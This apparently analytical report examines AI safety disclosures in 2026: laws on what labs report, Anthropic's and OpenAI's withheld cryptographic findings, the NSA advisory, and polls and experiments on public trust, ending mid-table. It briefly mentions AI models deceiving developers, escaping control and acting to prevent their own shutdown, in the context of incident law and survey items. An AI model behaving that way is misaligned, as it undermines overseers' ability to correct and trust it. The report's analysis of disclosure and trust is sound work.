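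The SAFE AI Act is the closest match to the request in the July letter. The draft would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It was one of three major proposals in Congress that had not become law by December 4, according to Transformer.

The White House preferred voluntary measures. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, under commitments signed with President Trump three weeks after Coxon's post. The post may have sped this up but can't have started it, because CNN had already described both talks in August about a voluntary framework for reviewing new models and an executive order on the subject from June.

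Sacks did not get the pause he wanted. Anthropic was due to go public on November 19, according to that morning's *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two weeks later, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described a new essay by Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*, which set out what AI legislation should contain and listed steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Coxon had closed by asking researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions". By December Amodei, his former chief executive, was publicly doing something similar, though he had talked about the risks for years and might well have written the essay anyway.

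## Disclosures that governments see in full and the public does not

AI companies give governments a good deal of information that the public never sees, partly because California and the European Union now require it and partly by private arrangement. The same risk assessment can therefore have an internal version, a long version for regulators and a shorter one for the public.

### What the law requires

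California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the Code.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
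|---|---|---|
| For the public | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk | Summaries of the framework and of each model report, if they are needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks |
| For officials only | Summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models, normally every three months; reports of critical safety incidents | The full framework and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
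| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What a company may remove | From the public copy: trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | From the public copy: sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards. From the officials' copy of a model report: only what national security law requires |

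European officials get the fuller documents, but the public has a stronger right to disclosure in California. A company that signed the Code can decide that a public summary is unnecessary, for example because its new model is no riskier than one already on the market. California's SB 53 has no such exception, and it requires companies to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, so a careful reader can see where the gaps are.

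California exempts incident reports and the summaries about internal use from its public records law, so journalists cannot get them through records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year, starting in 2027. California can also penalise a company up to $1 million for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though that is a small sum for a lab with billions in revenue.

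The cryptographic discoveries that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December fit neither SB 53 nor the Code well. SB 53 defines a critical incident by events such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A new attack on encryption that researchers find on purpose doesn't fit that definition, though it might belong in a summary about internal use if it were dangerous enough. The Code's model reports are due only when a model reaches the market. The two companies therefore had a lot of freedom to decide whom to tell.

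### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

| Subject | In the public statement | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Some of those that protect the internet, but not the new post-quantum standards | Which ones |
| The flaw | It is in the underlying mathematics and has always existed | The method of attack |
| Danger | No immediate threat to the public | What an attack would cost and what an attacker would need |
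| Discovery | Each company found weaknesses separately, "in recent months" | The exact dates, and whether both found the same weakness |
| Response | Both companies will move to the new standards by mid-2027, and critical systems sooner | How they have tightened security around their strongest models |

Post-quantum standards are encryption methods designed to resist future quantum computers. NIST, the US standards institute, published the first of them in 2024. Anthropic explained in the statement that they use different mathematics from the weakened methods.

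The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported these weaknesses" to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The reports are secret, so outsiders can't confirm that officials received everything, though the National Security Agency (NSA) could hardly have judged the danger without the details. Some people outside the US government also know more than the public does. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Matthew Prince of Cloudflare wrote on X that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details yet (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

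Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them did defenders very little harm.

On November 30 the company also published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Two days later the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to those standards faster, citing discoveries that it did not name. Anthropic's paper was the only public finding that even a specialist publication could connect with the warning, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that the push followed it. The paper was not the reason for the push, though. The NCSC's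 chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters the next day that the secret discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

### Cryptographers look for clues

Within hours of the NSA's warning, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had worked out a likely target from the wording of its technical advisory. The NSA told organisations to look for several older or weaker methods, including elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, but did not list RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026), he concluded that 256-bit curves, which secure much of the web, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be urgent only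 if quantum hardware had also advanced greatly, and nobody had mentioned such an advance.

The omission of P-256, the best known of these curves, is weaker evidence than it looks. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) cites the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who pointed out that the NSA had dropped the curve from its approved list a decade earlier. *What do we do with keys?* (Garrett, 2026) adds that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm in each family, so an omitted algorithm is not necessarily insecure.

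Valsorda's second clue is harder to explain away. The NSA now allowed organisations to use hybrids, which combine a post-quantum algorithm with an older one, although it had always advised against them. The most widely available hybrid includes a 256-bit curve, but traffic stays safe as long as the post-quantum algorithm is secure. Valsorda took the change as a sign that the agency wanted people to move quickly with whatever they had.

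In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he did not know the details. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin noticed that the NSA still accepted RSA, and suggested that AI had probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA depends on. But Prince, who had been briefed, had warned about RSA too.

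The bloggers' agreement is less impressive than it seems, because Schneier quoted Valsorda at length and Bellovin called Valsorda's analysis the best he had seen. Apart from Schneier's anonymous source, they were mostly interpreting one advisory with the help of one blog post.

"Broken" also has a special meaning here. Schneier explains that cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the weakness against a real system. The best attack in the public literature on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Imagine an attacker with a billion computers, each performing a billion steps per second:

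| Steps needed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (best published attack) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |
| 2⁶⁴ | About 18 seconds |

A cryptographer could call the curve broken in each of the last three cases. "No immediate threat" is easy to believe if the attack takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps but very hard to believe if it takes 2⁶⁴. Readers would therefore learn more from the number of steps than from anything else the companies could publish short of the attack itself. The blogger int08h was convinced that P-256 had a problem, but answered "No idea" to the question of how badly it was damaged.

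### Official confirmation in place of evidence

Whitehouse gave the strongest confirmation. He said that the discovery was new and valid, that it affected algorithms currently in use, and that he did not expect criminals to exploit it because it would remain "the domain of national security". He told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. His agency is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence service, whose mathematicians are among the few people able to check such a claim. But he would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

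The official statements corroborate one another less than a reader might assume from their number. The American agencies heard about the discovery from the companies, and the British agency heard about it from the Americans. ONCD, NSA, and CISA, which issued the reassuring notice of December 2, wrote that they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". Three days later the companies cited the government's announcement in their own statement. All of this could be accurate, but a mistake in the companies' account of how hard the attack is might have passed through every stage uncorrected.

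It would help to know whether the two labs found the same weakness. If they did so independently, the finding would be more credible, because both teams are unlikely to be mistaken. It would also be more worrying, because a third team could presumably find the weakness too.

The NSA's advice is hard to take on trust because the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that it had planted a weakness in a random-number generator that NIST had approved, and NIST later withdrew the generator. Cryptographers could therefore suspect that the agency had a hidden reason for steering people towards particular algorithms. Schneier, a critic of government surveillance, still took the warning seriously because "the NSA does not make these sorts of statements lightly".

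An organisation's actions can be better evidence than its announcements, especially if acting requires a sacrifice. Both labs have brought forward a migration they had planned for several years from now. According to int08h, Google's Chrome team plans to stop trusting P-256 keys that belong to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, on March 15, 2027. These steps make it harder to dismiss the warning as publicity. They don't show how serious the weakness is, because a cautious engineer would make the same change for a modest weakness or on the NSA's advice alone.

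The British agency has not changed its timetable, under which organisations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. Bellovin says the urgency also differs because the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and read them decades later, which matters far more to a spy agency than to someone buying a book online.

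### The Bitcoin market

Bitcoin owners could not wait for the details, because a thief who could work out their private keys could spend their coins. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that the price was at a two-year low by December 3. On the same day, four wallets that had been inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer kinds of address. The oldest addresses usually display the public key an attacker would start from, while newer ones can hide it until the owner spends the coins. Moving the coins costs almost nothing, so it made sense even for an owner who thought the rumours were probably false.

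The joint statement did little to calm the market. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The price had fallen by about a third that week. The statement did not say whether Bitcoin's own mathematics was safe, so a small, brief rise is unsurprising, though many things move Bitcoin on any given day.

### Should the companies have published more?

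Researchers who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker and wait for a fix, often for about 90 days, before publishing the details. The wait is much longer for a flaw in mathematics that the whole internet uses. The US government has set a 2030 deadline for federal systems to replace it, and some equipment may need new hardware. Publishing a working attack in December 2026 could have given criminals and foreign governments years to use it, which is a very strong reason to keep the method secret.

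It is a weaker reason to keep quiet about which algorithms are affected. Valsorda worked out a probable answer in an evening from public documents, and a foreign intelligence agency could do the same. Smaller companies are most likely to need a plain answer, because they have no cryptographers to interpret the NSA's footnotes. But an official answer would tell every rival lab exactly where to look, and some of those labs also have capable models. Outsiders can't weigh these risks well without knowing how hard the attack is to rediscover.

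Christopher Soghoian, who writes about privacy and national security, thinks the government has given too much weight to secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he argues that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly, and he wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The briefings would help the most, because twenty respected cryptographers who had seen the attack could say "this is real, and you have about five years" without explaining how it works. Readers would then no longer depend entirely on the companies and the agencies those companies had briefed.

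The labs could also prove some of their claims without revealing the method. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that one of Anthropic's July attacks, on HAWK, was easy to verify because it ran in a few hours, so anyone could test the code. To prove a practical attack on an elliptic curve, the company would not need to share code. An outsider could choose a public key and ask for the matching private key, which is easy to check and reveals little about how the lab found it. If the attack is still too slow for that, the lab could demonstrate it on a smaller curve. Either demonstration would confirm which kind of algorithm is weak, so it makes sense only once the companies have decided to disclose that.

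The companies defended their research by writing that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". Cryptographic systems do earn trust this way, because people publish the attempts. When a method survives a secret attack, it earns the trust of those who know about the attack, and everyone else has to take their word for it.

AI labs may soon make fewer attempts at mathematics that could break encryption. In late November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI for such work, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Soghoian, citing a Reuters report of December 6, writes that the NSA has since imposed a halt on this research at the labs and proposed rules for future work. He considers the halt unwise and expects it to fail. Schneier thinks OpenAI's restraint will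 help for a few months, until openly available models catch up. During a halt, the public could also infer less from the labs' silence about whether AI can break encryption.

### The June 2026 ban on foreign users

Governments also keep their own reasons secret. In June the US government cited national security when it banned foreign users, which led Anthropic to shut down Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

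There is no good public evidence that the company's own warnings led to the ban, although its system card had disclosed several safety regressions. "National security" is a very broad ground, and officials could have relied on the card, private briefings, their own tests or intelligence about foreign users.

Another warning from the same month makes the mistake easier. The Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told governments and businesses that frontier AI would threaten their computer systems within months. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that the statement named no AI company, then adds that recent industry discussion had focused on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anyone who skimmed the article could easily believe that the agencies had singled out Anthropic.

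The real reason for the ban matters to other companies. If officials acted on the system card, Anthropic lost the use of its two best models because it was candid, and a competitor might decide to publish less. A vaguer card would not have prevented the ban if officials acted on their own intelligence. The government could settle the question by publishing a short, redacted account of the evidence it used, much as SB 53 already requires companies to describe what they have left out.

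## Surveys: which sources the public, researchers and officials trust

When companies and governments keep their evidence secret, people must decide whether to believe them. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a fear that some people in those companies have also expressed.

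### Fear of AI and distrust of its makers

At least 47% of Americans must hold both views, since 73 + 74 − 100 = 47, and the true figure could be as high as 73%. Someone who thinks AI executives are reckless has a good reason to fear what they are building, but the fear can also come from elsewhere. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story about the AP-NORC poll, quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *The Terminator*.

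Asked which concerned them more, 52% of the Quinnipiac respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The September extinction warnings and the Hugging Face break-in were mostly about AI acting on its own, so the public's main worry differs from the one the labs' staff had just publicised.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on September 18, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The one-third figure for autonomous AI is lower because that question made people choose between concerns. Many of those who worry about autonomous AI presumably worry about misuse as well.

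People who distrust the companies' leaders may still trust a check on them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* describes a June 2026 report in which 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI, compared with 59% who had little or no confidence in American companies to develop it responsibly. A company that gets a federal agency to confirm its claims may therefore gain less public credibility than it expects.

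### Trust in AI companies

Surveys find different levels of trust partly because they ask about different people and tasks. Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026), for the Pew Research Center, reports on confidence in technology leaders in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers all businesses that use AI, which would include a bank with a chatbot.

| Source | Who the question was about | What people were trusting them to do | Share with at least some trust |
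|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Leaders of AI companies | Nothing in particular | 24% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses | Use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Ludwig, November 2026 | Technology leaders | Act in the public's best interests | 33% |

The 33% was lower than the figure for any other group Pew asked about. None of these questions was about whether company leaders tell the truth about danger. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked an equally broad question about the leaders of major AI companies. A respondent could call them untrustworthy because of lost jobs, electricity bills or something Elon Musk posted, and still believe a system card.

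People have a low opinion of the companies' motives. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace workers. But 71% also thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances. Britons' views seem similarly mixed. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that most have a negative opinion of AI firms, but that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular.

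Distrust of businesses' use of AI has been growing, especially among young adults. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share with none at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among adults of all ages, the share with at least some trust fell slightly, from 31% to 27%.

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether the people leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share answering no rose from 37% to 47%, while the share who didn't know enough to say fell from 54% to 46%. The share answering yes was 5% both times. Because the companies had so few supporters to lose on this question, most of the new distrust probably came from people who previously had no opinion.

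Trust can also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that, in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. The reversal was not visible in the overall level, which remained at 46%. A change of president is a more likely explanation than anything in a system card, since members of both parties would have read the same cards.

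### Before and after the September posts

Polls taken soon after the extinction warnings produced dramatic headlines. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll on the same subject. People who see a moderate risk are not necessarily terrified, and a single poll taken after the warnings can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

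The best comparison uses the same question from the same pollster. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September the figure was 53%. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. If the September margin was similar, the margin for the change is

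√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points

A true rise of more than about three points is therefore unlikely. But the question was about daily life, and someone newly frightened by Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction could still find AI useful for everyday tasks.

Other pairs of results only look comparable. The oldest figure in the table below is from a YouGov poll quoted in Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The February figure is from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

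| One result | Another result | Why the difference is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 37% concerned that AI could end the human race (March 2025) | 73% concerned that it could threaten human survival (September 2026) | "Threaten" is weaker than "end", and the pollsters differ |
| 80% concerned about AI (March 2026) | 73% concerned about human survival (September 2026) | The first question covers every kind of worry |
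| 63% say AI is advancing too quickly (February 2026) | 64% say it is developing too fast (October 2026) | In February, 16% answered "not sure"; the October answers left almost no room for this |
| 39% expect more harm than good (Gallup, 2026) | 53% expect more harm than good (Quinnipiac, September 2026) | 52% of Gallup's respondents said equal amounts of both |

Excluding people who were unsure in February, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly (63 / 84), which would make the October figure look like a fall. YouGov (2026) had already found 71% in early May. The differences between pollsters are too large for these figures to show a modest change in either direction, though a very large rise would probably have been visible.

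Interviewing the same people again would be much more informative. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,241 Americans surveyed in both early spring and early summer. The share of each full sample expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. Individuals' answers were less stable, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean that nobody's position had moved relative to anyone else's. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same months, so people can turn against something the industry does without changing their view of AI as a whole.

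If Annenberg interviewed these people again, it could find out who had become more worried since the summer and who had heard of Coxon. In both earlier surveys, about three-quarters had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, but this doesn't show whether they had noticed any particular disclosure.

### Whom people trust for guidance on safety

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked more directly about sources in an online survey of 2,000 American adults, which the polling firm Bryson Gillette conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. FLI is not neutral. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Three days after publishing this survey, it released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

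Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) found that the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety were AI researchers at universities, international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits, and independent technology journalists. About one person in five trusted nobody. FLI's summary puts trust in researchers and international bodies at 69%, apparently by combining several answers, and says that AI companies and their leaders were trusted significantly less. FLI, which sponsored the survey, is a nonprofit that employs researchers, so the result is slightly favorable to it.

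Respondents got their information about AI mainly from social media, traditional news and science communicators. Most people who trust university researchers' judgement will never read their papers, but they may still hear about the research through these sources, usually in a form that a journalist or influencer has chosen.

People who had never used AI (35%) and people who were very concerned about its long-term effects (30%) were more likely to trust nobody. This was also fairly common among the most knowledgeable quarter of respondents (26%). A lab that wants to reassure the most worried people will therefore have trouble finding a source they trust.

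Bryson Gillette measured knowledge with 16 questions about what AI can already do. People with low scores trusted AI company executives and engineers about as much as they trusted university researchers. This group had only about 300 people, so its margin of error is nearly six points and the survey could have missed a real difference.

High scorers were also more worried, with 79% considering possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. FLI takes this to mean that people who know more want tighter safeguards. But the scoring partly builds in that result, because two of the "correct" answers were that AI can already deceive people and can already act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who had heard of and believed the labs' most alarming stress tests therefore got extra marks for knowledge. Recalculating the scores without those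 two questions would be an easy way to check how much this matters.

People's own estimates of their knowledge are also unreliable. In the Rutgers survey, 59% of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average, and daily users got 49%. Random guessing would average 50%. These scores may understate what people know if they could skip statements they were unsure of, but they're still poor, and most respondents would struggle with a system card.

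FLI's position may have influenced some of its survey's policy questions, but differences in question format also matter. Bryson Gillette, which conducted the survey, asked people to rate each approach separately. It found that 64% supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until it was proven safe and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% must have supported both. A year later, Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. A politician could honestly cite either 64% or 30% as support for stopping.

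University researchers were trusted well before ChatGPT. The Center for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that 50% trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military. University researchers came first in both this survey and FLI's, but the percentages can't be compared because FLI asked about advice on AI's dangers, not about building it.

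Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center reported in a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* paper that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general. They measured perceptions of several qualities, including credibility and prudence (taking enough care to avoid unintended consequences). Doubts about AI scientists' prudence were the main reason for the more negative view.

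This distinction matters for safety disclosures. People who think AI scientists are careless but competent have much more reason to believe a scientist who says something has gone wrong than one who says everything is under control.

### Belief and priority

People can believe in a danger without making it a political priority. In a June 2026 poll by the online magazine The Argument, 27% of respondents thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. Even if all of the 6% expected extinction, that leaves 21% of respondents, more than three-quarters of those who expected extinction, who ranked two other issues above AI.

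Some of them may not have meant "likely" very seriously. Others may have thought extinction was far off, or that they could do nothing about it by voting. Theusch, the truck driver, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His biggest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture on the interstate.

Either figure alone could mislead a legislator, who might expect many letters about extinction from the 27% or conclude from the 6% that voters think the danger is imaginary. The poll came before the September warnings, which may have changed both figures. Asking the two questions again would show whether fear had turned into political pressure.

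### What AI researchers believe

AI researchers also rank extinction low among their worries, even though many of them take it seriously. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Evan Hubinger's estimate was therefore fairly ordinary in his profession. But when a different group of AI researchers answered an open question about what worried them most, only 3% prioritized existential risks.

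These results are compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and misinformation a 95% chance can still name misinformation as their top worry. That answer doesn't reveal how likely they think extinction is, so asking researchers to estimate the danger a lab describes is a better way to find out whether they support its warning.

Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 experts to find out why they disagree. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts who were least concerned were also the least familiar with such ideas.

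Field suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but the survey can't show that unfamiliarity causes low concern. The cause could equally run the other way, since researchers who find the subject silly are unlikely to read about it. Some experts may also have rejected the arguments without learning the jargon. A short course for sceptical researchers, with a survey before and after, would be a better test.

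Researchers are far more optimistic than the public about AI, but trust AI companies only slightly more. In Pew's comparison, published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 55% of the experts had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, as did 59% of the public. The figure was about 60% among experts at universities and about 40% among those at private companies.

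The gap between universities and companies has at least two plausible explanations, and both are probably true to some extent. Company researchers may know about safety work that outsiders can't see, and they may think well of their employer because it pays them. Readers who treat "AI researchers" as one trusted group should at least ask who employs them.

In an older survey, from 2019, 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences rated how much they trusted a wider range of organisations to develop and manage AI in the public interest. They trusted international and scientific organisations most. They had moderate trust in most Western technology companies, but low trust in Facebook and in national militaries. In 2018, the American public had trusted the US military almost as much as it trusted university researchers. A Pentagon endorsement might therefore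 increase the public's trust in a lab but reduce AI researchers' trust in it, or might have in 2019.

The low score for Facebook also points to a weakness in the recent polls. Questions about "AI companies" or "their leaders" average over firms that people may see very differently. Anthropic and Meta disclose very different amounts, and a question that groups them together can't show whether the public gives either company credit for what it discloses.

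### Surveys of officials

Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials about AI in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Many officials felt poorly informed and unprepared to make decisions about it. A majority supported federal oversight, and Republican support rose noticeably between the two surveys. The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to bring innovation.

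The survey is useful for showing what local officials wanted, but it focused on AI's effects and regulation, and local officials such as county commissioners have little reason to read a frontier lab's system card. Interviews and hearings make it easier to judge how far officials trust the labs. For example, Reuel and colleagues found that all five of their policy participants cared whether a developer had reported its own results.

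Congress would be hard to survey because it has only 535 voting members. Even a random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine points, and the members who replied would not be a random sample. Those interested in AI would be more likely to answer, and an aide might fill in the form. Surveying aides openly would probably be more useful, since they decide which disclosures a member sees.

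The questions would need to be specific, because asking members whether they trust Anthropic would mostly reveal their party and their opinion of regulation. A better survey would show them a sentence from a system card and ask how likely it is to be true and what they would want to see before relying on it in a hearing.

### What stated trust leaves out

Surveys of the public have the same problem, because a single rating of trust cannot capture how someone responds to both warnings and reassurances. For example, a reader might think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous and believe that labs nearly always call their products safe. This reader expects a lab to issue a warning 20% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe, and to issue a reassurance otherwise.

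| What the lab publishes | Calculation | Reader's new estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) | 18% |
| A reassurance | (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) | 9% |

The warning nearly doubles the reader's estimate, but the reassurance hardly changes it. This reader would tell a pollster, reasonably given their beliefs, that AI companies can't be trusted, yet a lab's warning would still change their estimate considerably. A reader who thinks warnings are advertising would give the pollster the same answer but ignore the warning. The 74% in the Quinnipiac poll could include any mix of these two kinds of reader.

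Survey categories also fit real speakers badly. Hubinger is an AI researcher at an AI company, and people say they trust AI researchers but not AI companies. Coxon worked for an AI company until the day he posted. Geoffrey Hinton is a retired university professor who used to work for Google. Ranking "university researchers" above "company engineers" doesn't show what a respondent would think of any of these three.

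People may not know how they would react, either. In March, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had used AI to research topics they were curious about, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Some of them no doubt check the answers, but others probably rely on a source they say they distrust, and they may treat an AI company's safety claims the same way. Only experiments that vary a message's apparent author can settle this.

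## Experiments on wording, format and messenger

Researchers have run very few experiments on AI safety disclosures. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate reports, unemployment figures or supermarket cameras, so applying their findings to a system card takes some judgement.

Researchers usually express the size of an effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Psychologists call an effect of 0.2 small. At that size, a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group 56% of the time, compared with 71% for an effect of 0.8, which they call large.

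### Words for probability

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a fixed scale of probability terms. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability the panel meant. Sixty-five volunteers got no definitions, 67 could open the panel's table of definitions at any time, and 91 saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

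| Term | Panel's definition | Median estimate, no numbers in the text | Median estimate, numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the text, the typical reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean about one chance in three. A quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. The table of definitions hardly helped. Only 6% of those who could consult it gave a range for "very likely" that matched the official one, compared with 3% of those who could not. Printing the numbers in the sentence worked better, but 41% of estimates still fell outside the panel's range, down from 53%.

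The volunteers were not a random sample of the public, and the first 79 took part before the versions with printed numbers were available, so the comparison was not fully randomised. But readers in 24 countries, working in 17 languages, later made the same mistake of reading every term as closer to 50% than intended, and printed numbers helped them too.

None of this research was about AI, but Anthropic used similar words when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low". Many readers might see little difference between "low" and "very low". A published scale would help less than one might hope, and scales also define the same words differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three scales, which define "likely" as 66–100% (the IPCC), 66–90% (the European Food Safety Authority) and 60–90% (NATO).

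*Verbal probabilities* can express vagueness without false precision, which is a respectable reason for organisations to prefer them to numbers. A lab that printed "0.3%" for the risk of catastrophe would deserve some criticism, but it could print a wide range instead. Budescu and colleagues found that people who saw narrower ranges gave narrower estimates, so readers do seem to take the width into account. They also recommend defining the event precisely, as Barrett and colleagues do for safety cases.

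### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A company might avoid ranges for fear of looking incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this concern in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing a number, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the number, while others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table combines the four experiments and gives effects in standard deviations, compared with showing the number alone.

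| How the text expressed uncertainty | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
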